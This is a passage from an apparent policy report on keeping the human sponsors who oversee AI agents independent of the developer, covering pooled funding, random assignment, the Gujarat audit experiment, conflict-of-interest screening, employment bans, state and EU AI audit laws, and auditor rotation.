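A regulator might employ the sponsors itself or appoint private ones. It has not bought the system and can look across many institutions. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to see when public bodies do the work themselves. Public bodies tended to do more of it where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies only judge the auditors.

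On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. The comparison describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well the auditing works, so it can't show that a regulator's sponsors would catch more defects.

Cost is a limit. At 12 sponsors per agency, a regulator covering 100 similar agencies would need 1,200 sponsors, whose pay would total $72 million a year. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions may need hundreds of employees for advanced AI audits alone. They suggest funding the work with a mix of public money and industry fees, which is close to a pooled fund.

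Regulators can also have interests of their own. A government that has promised to modernise public services with AI may not want its regulator's sponsors to suspend agents. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator had too few staff to inspect all the polluting firms. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) says that the state government's emphasis on growth had led to more industry than the regulator could keep up with.

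### Pooled payment and assignment by lot

A pooled fund takes the payment away from the developer, and a lottery takes away everyone's choice of sponsor. A full version would work like this:

1. A body independent of the developers admits qualified people to a list.
2. Every developer pays a compulsory levy, set in advance according to how many agents it has in use.
3. Software draws a sponsor for each agent, and the developer cannot reject the result because it dislikes the sponsor's record.
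4. The fund pays all sponsors at the same rate, whatever they decide.
5. Only the fund can dismiss a sponsor, on grounds set out beforehand.

The lottery protects an institution from the worst selection but also gives up the best. In the running example, drawing from a large list that is half lenient would on average produce an even mix, which catches 180 of the 240 defects, and about 85% of the groups drawn would catch between 160 and 200. That is far better than the 120 caught when a developer picks only lenient people, but a group of only careful people, picked by a well-informed committee, could catch all 240. Drawing lots therefore makes most sense when nobody can be trusted to choose, or when only the developer knows the candidates well. It also gives people on the list less reason to become lenient, because leniency no longer brings them more work.

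The levy has to be compulsory. Suppose a fund pays 60 sponsors a total of $3.6 million a year, and one developer's agents need 12 of them. That developer contributes $720,000, a fifth of the money. If it can leave, the fund's managers have a reason to keep it happy. The fund also needs several contributors. All the agents in the running example come from one developer, so a levy at that agency alone would collect money from only that developer.

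### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for this kind of reform comes from pollution auditing. Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid these firms. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate, but everyone involved agreed that the audits were unreliable. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

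Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others they made four changes:

- Random assignment: each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers drew for it.
- Central payment: a central fund paid 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants under the old rules reported paying.
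- Re-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- Incentive pay: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results showed how unreliable the old audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

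Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

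Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

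Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant could expect serious consequences. A developer likewise has little reason to improve its agent if the committee accepts proposals over the sponsor's objections.

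Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They caution that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant under the new system got all four and there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes may also depend on each other. Central payment alone would still let plants choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment with a very low fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements, and without re-checks, side payments could easily undermine a high fee. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when incentive pay began, which hints that the pay mattered. But this was a comparison over time, and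 something else could have changed at the start of that year.

Gujarat adopted part of the system in 2015, after waiting three years for court approval. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie reports that the state had still not introduced the on-site re-checks in 2019. The experiment therefore does not show that the adopted version works as well as the one tested. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them.

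The central payments in the experiment came from money raised for the study, so it did not test whether developers would accept a levy. The auditors' work was also different from a sponsor's in three ways that matter:

- Pollution can be measured twice with the same equipment, which made it easy to pay for accuracy. Whether a pilot study was big enough to justify a new rule is much harder to score.
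- Many auditors were apparently making numbers up. Changing their incentives could stop this, but a sponsor who sincerely reads weak evidence too kindly might not respond in the same way.
- Auditors spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons. A sponsor may need months to learn how an agent fails, so a new draw every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

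The low price of the old audits also suggests a risk in paying sponsors too little. If a careful sponsor spends eight hours on each of 200 proposals, the job takes 1,600 hours, close to a full working year. If a fund halved the salary, its sponsors might take second jobs and skim the files, even if none of them had any tie to the developer.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers for AI

Policymakers are now arguing about the same questions for companies that check AI systems. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes that the government set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder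 of Anthropic, described a similar system in 2023. According to Scholl, their system would also let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers, which Fathom's would not.

Supporters argue that these proposals would let governments decide how much risk is acceptable without becoming experts in testing. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics. Competing verifiers would also have a reason to develop better tests. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do everything themselves.

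Scholl objects that the verifiers would compete to please developers. A developer would prefer the quickest and cheapest verifier, and a verifier that asked for more than the minimum would lose business. Some of the developer's customers might not object, because they would not bear the full cost of an accident either. The threat of losing a licence would do little to change this if punishment took years. Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies also had government certification, but would have lost market share immediately if they had refused to rate bad loans highly.

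California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says some evaluators have told her that they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, which quotes her, also reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

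Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. This would stop a developer from threatening to withhold a fee. But if the developer still chose the evaluator, evaluators with a reputation for leniency would still get work. Duflo and colleagues expected the same result from central payment without random assignment. Pooled payment therefore answers Scholl's objection only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

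Scholl also considers random assignment and argues that it would remove the competition meant to make private verifiers innovate. This is true if verifiers compete only for developers' business, but a fund could make them compete on accuracy by giving more pay or more work to those whose findings hold up. Gujarat's incentive pay was a simple version of this. Rewarding accuracy is harder for AI, where serious faults may take years to appear and evaluators may disagree about what counts as one, but the fund could start with faults that are easy to confirm.

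A separate body could also supervise the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and Raji and colleagues discuss an audit oversight board. The United States created a body like this for company auditors in 2002. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad work and imposes fines, but companies still hire their own auditors. Such a board can remove the worst verifiers, but the others still gain by pleasing their clients.

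A board would do more good if it also maintained the list that a lottery draws from. In the running example, if the board used past records to remove half of the lenient people from the list, lenient people would make up a third of those left, and the agency's sponsors would catch an average of 200 defects a year instead of 180.

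## Screening candidates for financial ties and past or future employment

A lottery can still draw someone who owns the developer's shares, so somebody has to check the candidates before they go on the list. Screening means finding out what ties each candidate has to the developer, judging how serious they are, and deciding what to do about each one. It covers existing ties and, through employment bans, jobs a sponsor might take later.

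No one seems to have tested a screening procedure on AI sponsors. The evidence comes from studies of credit analysts, government lawyers and advisers in laboratory experiments. Most of the legal rules come from AI auditing, which is similar work. But an auditor is usually a firm with several clients, while a sponsor is one person who may have no other income.

### Listing and grading the ties

A workable procedure has five steps:

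1. The candidate declares every tie to the developer from the past three years, and any they expect, for themselves and their household.
2. The developer separately declares everything it has given the candidate, and the screener compares the two lists.
3. The screener grades each tie by how much the candidate stands to lose by objecting to the system.
4. The institution excludes the candidate, requires a sale, has them step aside from certain decisions (recusal), or settles for disclosure.
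5. The sponsor updates the declaration every quarter, and within 14 days of any important change.

The developer's list shows any ties the candidate forgot or left out. American drug and medical device makers already have to disclose their payments to doctors in a public database, so patients don't have to rely on the doctors' own declarations.

| Tie | What to ask | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or a paid board seat | Employer, pay, notice period | Exclude |
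| Shares, options and tokens | Value, and whether the holder can sell | Require a sale |
| Consulting and speaking fees | Three-year total, unpaid invoices, work expected | Exclude during the work and for a year afterwards |
| Grants, free computing, early access to models | Who decides on renewal, and who depends on it | Exclude until it ends, or replace it |
| Family | Jobs and shares of a partner or close relative | Treat as the candidate's own if they share a household |
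| Job talks | Any contact about work, including through recruiters | Exclude |
| Past employment | Dates, role, deferred pay | Exclude for a fixed time |

The 14-day and quarterly deadlines come from the House of Stake Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy (v1.0 Draft)* (2025), written for the body that governs NEAR, a blockchain network. The draft sorts conflicts into four levels. People with no conflict take part freely. People with only an apparent conflict disclose it and consider stepping aside. Those with a real conflict must disclose it and recuse themselves, and if the conflict is obvious to others, they must also leave the discussion.

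The draft's examples are useful for sponsors because several involve no current payment. Under the draft, a person has a real conflict if they advise a project without pay, have a partner who works for it, have agreed to accept money from it later, or own a stake in a competitor. Someone who once worked for a project but has no remaining interest in it has only an apparent conflict.

The top two levels are less useful because they differ only in whether other people can see the conflict, and hidden shares can bias a sponsor as much as publicly known ones. A forum member who commented on the draft suggested grading by money instead, with holdings or income worth up to 5% of the organisation's yearly budget counting as minor. But the grade should depend on how large the possible loss is for that person, not on the organisation's budget. If the budget were $10 million, a $500,000 holding would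 count as minor for anyone.

If the developer's shares are easy to sell, banning direct holdings is simpler than arguing about a threshold, and selling the shares costs the candidate little. The institution needs to be more tolerant of indirect holdings. If a candidate has $200,000 in an index fund and 5% of the fund is in the developer, the indirect stake is $10,000, and a 2% fall in the developer's shares costs the candidate $200.

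### Three invented candidates

Three people apply to sponsor one of the agency's 12 agents.

The first candidate is an engineer who left the developer eight months ago. She knows the agent better than any other applicant, but she still owns $400,000 of shares in the developer, a private company, and cannot sell them until it lists on a stock exchange or offers to buy them back. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages assets without telling the owner what is in them, would not help, because she would know that the trustee couldn't sell the shares either. Recusal from this developer's agents would leave her with nothing to do, since the agency has no other agents. The agency should exclude her until she has sold the shares and a year has passed since she left. In the meantime, she could answer a sponsor's technical questions, as long as the sponsor knows about the shares and makes the decisions.

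The second candidate is an academic whose laboratory receives $150,000 a year and free computing from the developer. He earns nothing from this himself, so a form that asks only about personal income would not reveal the conflict. But the grant pays two of his researchers and comes up for renewal in ten months. If he suspends the agent, the developer may not renew the grant, and the researchers may lose their jobs. The agency should exclude him until the grant has ended and he has agreed not to apply for another, or until his university has replaced the money. If the grant had ended two years ago, with no prospect of a new one, disclosure would probably be enough.

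The third candidate is a civil servant from another department. She owns no shares, has never worked for the developer and has received nothing from it, but she has had two interviews for a job there that would pay $50,000 more than her present one. She would come out best of the three in a check of past and present ties, although she is the only one trying to impress the developer. The agency should exclude her while the talks last. If she withdraws from them in writing, she could serve under a rule that bars her from joining the developer for a year afterwards. If the developer turned her down, she might be too harsh on its agent, so the committee should also know about any rejection.

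### Why disclosure often fails

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, since the institution only needs a form and loses no candidates. But it relies on the people who read the form to correct for the conflict, and they are often bad at this.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest. Volunteers earned more for accurately estimating the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another volunteer who had looked at the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this.

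| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded accuracy | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| Rewarded high estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewarded high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset how much the advisers had raised it. They guessed higher and earned less than estimators who didn't know.

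Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some expected the other person to discount their advice, so they exaggerated to make up for it. Others felt freer to give biased advice once the other person had been warned. The three researchers' later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found support for both.

A sponsor has less room to exaggerate than these advisers did, because a committee can check a proposal against its data and compare it with the sponsor's earlier work. The experiments were also short and used volunteers with small sums at stake. But the committee's problem is harder in one respect. An estimator who knows that the adviser wants a high number can at least lower the guess, whereas a committee that learns its sponsor owns shares still doesn't know which 20 of the agent's 200 yearly proposals have a serious defect. If it discounted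 all 200 equally, it would reject sound proposals too.

Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, apparently because they did not want to seem biased. A public register of ties could therefore persuade a candidate to sell shares or decline a consulting contract before applying, but it would do little for the engineer, who cannot sell.

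The 2011 paper also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A committee that must use a conflicted sponsor could ask someone without ties to assess the most important proposals separately, then read the two assessments together.

House of Stake, the NEAR body, eventually chose to rely mainly on disclosure. The policy it ratified, Hack Humanity's *NEAR House of Stake Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), dropped the draft's mandatory recusal. Conflicted people must disclose the conflict before taking part, and may then participate in ways they judge to "serve rather than harm the decision process". Hack Humanity, a contractor to the NEAR Foundation, disclosed its own tie and promised that its team would abstain or not vote on the policy.

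Hack Humanity's reason for the change was that anyone can hold NEAR's tokens and vote, often without revealing who they are, so the organisation frequently can't detect a conflict. It also argued that repeated breaches of strict rules would damage the organisation's legitimacy, and that opponents could use accusations of conflict to slow down decisions. One commenter replied that anyone with a large financial interest could always claim to have indispensable expertise, and asked who would decide. The answer was that a screening committee makes these judgements about the delegates it endorses, and that the organisation's constitution allows it to remove people for cause. Another commenter still thought it unclear who would enforce the policy.

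The argument that such rules can't be enforced is reasonable for anonymous token holders, but it hardly applies to sponsors, because the agency knows the names of all 12, pays or approves them, and can ask the developer about each one.

### Employment bans

An employment ban can apply before a person becomes a sponsor, after they stop, or both. A ban on past employment is meant to avoid conflicts from loyalty to former colleagues, deferred pay, and the awkwardness of finding faults in one's own work, while a ban on later employment is meant to keep the hope of a job from influencing a sponsor's decisions.

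The best-known model is section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked at the firm and "participated in any capacity in the audit" of that company during the year before the audit began. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later extended the rule to anyone at the company who oversees financial reporting, but exempted people other than the partners in charge who had spent ten hours or less on the audit.

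The auditor can still take the job. If they do, the company needs a new audit firm and the old firm loses a client. The rule therefore puts the consequences on two organisations that the regulator can still reach, instead of on an individual who has already left. For sponsors, an institution could write a similar condition into its contract with the developer:

- The developer's agents may not submit proposals if, in the past 12 months, the developer has hired or paid anyone who sponsored one of those agents.
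- The condition also covers payments by the developer's affiliates and contractors, and payments to the former sponsor's household.
- The developer must report any job talks with a current sponsor within 14 days.

This is wider than Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers only a few senior positions, because a developer can reward a helpful sponsor with any well-paid post, or with a consulting contract that involves hardly any work. The narrower limit makes sense if the main worry is a former auditor who uses inside knowledge to get the accounts past old colleagues.

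The length of the ban is a compromise. A developer can't openly promise to hire a sponsor in return for leniency, so the sponsor has to trust an informal, unenforceable understanding. A one-year ban makes relying on it riskier, because by then the manager who hinted at the job may have left or lost interest. In the earlier example, the hoped-for job added $30,000 to the cost of objecting, and a ban that halved the sponsor's chances of getting the job would halve that sum. A five-year ban would discourage favours more, but it would also put off good candidates who have no intention of doing any.

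If former employees of the developer must wait too long before becoming sponsors, their knowledge may be out of date. An engineer who left three years ago may never have seen the current version of the developer's agent. Shares remain a conflict of interest for as long as the candidate holds them, so the waiting period should end only when a year has passed and the candidate has sold any shares.

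The institution can compensate sponsors for a ban after service. If three of the agency's 12 sponsors leave each year and it pays each half their salary during the one-year ban, this costs $90,000 a year, or 12.5% of its spending on sponsors' pay. Paying nothing is more defensible where former sponsors can easily find work outside the developer.

Enforcement is difficult because the institution has little power over a person who no longer works for it. Excluding the developer is a stronger sanction, but the agency would lose proposals it has paid for, as it does when a sponsor suspends an agent. A manager may therefore prefer to overlook the breach. A fixed payment in the contract, say $100,000 for each early hire, would be easier to collect, and the rule committee rather than the purchasing department should decide whether the developer owes it.

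### Evidence on people who change sides

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated, and compared their ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers more favourably relative to the other agency's ratings, but did not do so for the other companies they covered. Market measures of credit quality also suggested that the favourable ratings had become less informative.

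The comparison with the other companies is the most useful part of the study, because an analyst who was simply generous would have rated them all generously. An analyst might still have sincerely admired one company and joined it for that reason. Investors would then have received the same inflated rating, even though the analyst wasn't seeking a reward.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found contrary evidence in the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms defending clients against the SEC had on average been tougher, by measures such as whether the case named the chief executive as a defendant. They should have been more lenient if they had been going easy on companies to get jobs. The researchers suggest that they were showing off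 their skills. However, some results for lawyers based in Washington did fit the explanation that lawyers went easy on companies to get jobs.

The two findings are compatible because the future employers wanted different things. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits from hiring someone who knows how to win SEC cases, and a tough record may impress its clients. A company has much less reason to want an analyst who gave it a poor rating. A sponsor who hopes to join the developer is more like the credit analysts, while one who hopes to join an AI evaluation firm, a university or a regulator is more like the SEC lawyers and may become stricter to build a reputation.

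This is a reason to ban moves to the developer and its affiliates but leave the rest of the field open, because a ban on all AI work would remove the rewards for being strict as well as those for being lenient. Neither study tested a ban, however. They show how people behaved before changing jobs, so an institution has to infer how they would have behaved if they had been barred from the new job for a year.

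In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers analysts who leave a rating agency for a company they helped to rate in the previous year. The agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and correct it if necessary. An institution could do the same when a sponsor leaves for the developer. Re-reading the last three months of proposals at eight hours each would take up to 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. Unlike a ban, a review doesn't restrict anyone's career, and sponsors who expect one have a reason to be careful before they leave. But it comes too late to stop a bad rule from taking effect.

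### What AI laws and standards require

The current rules on independence in AI auditing are the closest thing to ready-made rules for sponsors, although none was written for that purpose. Four of them are already law.

| Law | Timing | Money | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 31 | In application since August 2025 | Independence from the developer, its competitors and others with an economic interest | No direct part in developing, marketing or using high-risk AI; no fixed waiting period |
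| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | 12-month wait after a relevant job; no job-seeking during the audit |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Market-rate fees allowed, but not fees that depend on results | No employment ban |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from January 2028 | No financial interest in either direction; no fees that depend on results | Outside the financial-interest clause |

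The EU rule applies to notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These bodies may not offer consultancy services that could compromise their independence. They must also be independent of the developer's competitors, which is an unusual and sensible requirement, since someone with a stake in a rival could gain by failing a good system. But the rule has limited reach because developers of most high-risk systems may assess their own products.

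California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on past and future employment. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs for its AI systems to comply with state law. An audit firm may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and their job involved material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.

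The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version of the bill that barred auditors from accepting employment with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law has no such ban, so an auditor can ask the company for a job right after signing the report. The earlier bill also applied its waiting period to anyone the company had employed in the previous year, whatever their role.

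Enforcement of AB 1405 depends on complaints. The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate a reported violation, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the reported violation. Audit firms may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. Removal from the register would be a serious penalty for a firm but would have little effect on an individual who had already left auditing to work for a developer. According to CalMatters, licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Two auditors of the same system could therefore face different rules about the same tie, though the accountants' rules aren't necessarily more lenient.

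SB 813, signed on the same day, covers organisations that the state will designate as expert verifiers. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and is operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses. Each year, verifiers must report any funding changes that affect their independence. The state must also develop a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers that takes conflicts into account. The law does not require developers to hire a verifier.

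Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that large developers of the most advanced models must commission these audits every year from January 2028. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The wording clearly covers an audit firm that owns the developer's shares. It is less clear whether it covers shares owned by one of the firm's employees, and a job interview with the developer isn't normally a financial interest.

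Voluntary proposals cover individuals in more detail. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Others working on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers, but do not specify how long. They report that AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI models, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Signing up to AEF-1 is voluntary, and disclosure has the weaknesses already described.

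Other industries often doubt an audit firm's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits suit AI, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. A firm that audited only such companies, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%. An individual sponsor cannot meet this limit if the developer pays the salary, since 100% of the income then comes from one company. The limit only makes sense for a sponsor's outside earnings, with the institution or a pooled fund paying the salary.

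California may soon add to its rules. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a group of experts will advise the governor in November 2026 on whether to set standards for adequate AI audits and whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who disclose and work to reduce their conflicts of interest.

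### Ties that the rules miss

An institution that copied any one of these texts for its sponsors would let some of the three candidates through. AB 1405 would bar the engineer because of both her shares and her recent job, and it would bar the civil servant while she was talking to the developer. It might also bar the academic if someone judged that his grant was a financial relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair his independence, but he could argue that the money goes to the university. A rule for sponsors should name grants, free computing and access to models.

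A rule about employees can miss contractors. Someone who spent a year working on the developer's agent through a staffing company was never "employed by" the developer. AB 1405 stops auditors from evaluating their own work, but it defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a firm that has just hired this contractor could argue that the work was not its own. It is safer to ask whether a candidate has worked on the system, whoever paid them.

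Affiliates raise a similar problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate as a person who controls another person, is controlled by them, or shares a controller with them, directly or through intermediaries. A sponsor rule could use this definition to cover parent companies and subsidiaries, but it would miss a cloud provider that owns 20% of the developer without controlling it. The provider's employees may still hold shares whose value depends on the developer's success. Adding any company that owns more than, say, 5% of the developer would close most of this gap.

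A sponsor who owns shares in a rival developer has the opposite incentive, because they might gain if the agency suspended its agents and bought the rival's instead. The committee might well take the sponsor's many objections as a sign of strictness and be pleased. But the sponsor could block sound proposals and weaken the committee's trust in objections generally. The sale requirement should therefore also cover direct holdings in any company that competes for the agency's business.

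A sponsor's unspoken hope of a future job is the hardest tie to screen for, because the sponsor has nothing to declare yet and a rule against negotiating during service doesn't cover it. Only a ban on taking such a job after service reduces what the sponsor can expect to gain. The removal of that ban from AB 1405 is therefore the law's most important weakness as a model for sponsors.

Strict screening can also exclude the people who understand the system best. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. In the running example, the engineer might catch 15 of her agent's 20 serious defects a year despite her shares, while a candidate with no ties and little experience might catch 12. Choosing that candidate over the engineer would then let three more defects through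 each year.

As a compromise, the paper would let recent employees do specific technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake. The agency would then make the inexperienced candidate the sponsor and the engineer an adviser. This could fail if the sponsor signed whatever the engineer wrote. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could serve as a "front", and suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. An agency could also have the sponsor assess each proposal in writing before seeing the engineer's assessment, and keep both on file.

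## Rotating sponsors

Screening checks a sponsor's ties to the developer at the start, but familiarity grows afterwards. Rotation limits this by replacing the sponsor after a fixed term, regardless of the quality of their work. If the term is not renewable, the hope of renewal can't influence the sponsor's judgment. A new sponsor may also notice what the previous one missed.

Suppose the sponsor in the running example serves three years, after which the developer can offer three more. The second term is worth $180,000, and objecting again raises the risk of losing it by 25 percentage points, so objecting costs the sponsor an expected $45,000. That cost falls to zero if the sponsor serves a single term that nobody can extend, or cut short except for misconduct.

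A sponsor who knows that someone else will soon take over has a reason to work carefully in their final year. Researchers on auditing call this the embarrassment effect. It is probably stronger for auditors than for sponsors, because a company's accounts carry over from one year to the next and a new auditor runs into old mistakes. A new sponsor has 200 proposals of their own to read and no need to open the old ones. An agency that wants this effect could require each new sponsor to review 20 proposals that their predecessor forwarded, which would take four weeks at eight hours per proposal.

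No one seems to have tested rotation on AI sponsors, so the evidence here is about company auditors. Raji and colleagues treat rotation requirements, along with selection and pay, as part of what makes an auditor independent.

### Choices in a rotation rule

A rotation rule has to settle five things:

- how long the term lasts, and whether anyone can renew it;
- whether only the person has to leave, or the firm that employs them as well;
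- how long a former sponsor must stay away before returning;
- whether all the sponsors change at once or a few at a time;
- who picks the successor.

American rules require individual audit partners to rotate. According to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), the SEC lets the lead partner, the accountant in charge of an audit, serve a client for five consecutive years. The partner must then stay off that client's audit for five years. The same limits apply to a second partner who reviews the work. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, lead partners could normally serve seven years and return after two.

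The European Union also requires listed companies to change the audit firm itself after ten years, or after 20 if they put the contract out to tender. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, report that the original proposal was for six years. The American audit regulator considered rotating firms too, but dropped the idea in 2014 under political pressure.

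Sponsor rotation falls between these two models. Only one person leaves, as in partner rotation. But an audit firm keeps its methods, its files and most of the team when a partner leaves, whereas a sponsor works alone and takes much of the knowledge about the agent with them. Replacing a sponsor may therefore lose as much knowledge as replacing an audit firm.

### What happened when auditors rotated

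Some of the strongest evidence for rotation comes from China, where researchers had data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, compared the years around a compulsory change of partner with other years. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, gives the figures:

| Year | Share of audits with corrections |
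|---|---|
| Departing partner's last year | 77% |
| New partner's first year | 75% |
| Years unaffected by rotation | 66% |

Nearly twice as many corrections lowered reported profits as raised them, and those that lowered profits did so by 16.2% on average. The rise in the last year fits the embarrassment effect, because the departing partner still knew the client as well as before.

The result may not hold everywhere. Zhang was not surprised by it, because personal relationships are important in China and a long association between auditor and client may encourage collusion there. Two partners also share responsibility for each Chinese audit, and only one of them rotates. Both must rotate in Taiwan, where a 2009 study found no improvement, according to Horton and colleagues. This suggests that keeping one experienced person in place may help, although the two countries differ in other ways.

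Horton and colleagues studied 227 Italian listed companies from 2006 to 2012, when the law required a new audit partner after six years and a new audit firm after nine. They looked for accounting entries that the company's sales and cash flows did not explain, a common sign that managers have manipulated profits. Their three measures of such entries were 26% to 36% lower in years when a new partner took over. The firm also changed in 76 of the 150 partner changes, but this brought no further improvement.

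The American study is much larger and found almost no effect. Gipper and colleagues used confidential data on 3,333 companies and 3,852 partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On most measures, audit quality neither fell during a partner's five years nor rose under a successor, and the sample was large enough to detect even small changes in some of these measures. However, companies announced corrections to earlier accounts more often in the two years after a change, which may be because some new partners found old mistakes.

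These results don't show that a sponsor could safely stay for 20 years. American partners normally had to leave after five years, which Gipper and colleagues suggest may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. Horton and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the difference from Italy. An American partner usually hands over to a colleague, and correcting the earlier work could damage their firm's reputation. Italian partners knew that a different firm would eventually take over. Horton and colleagues couldn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an agency would gain little by rotating sponsors who all work for the same contractor.

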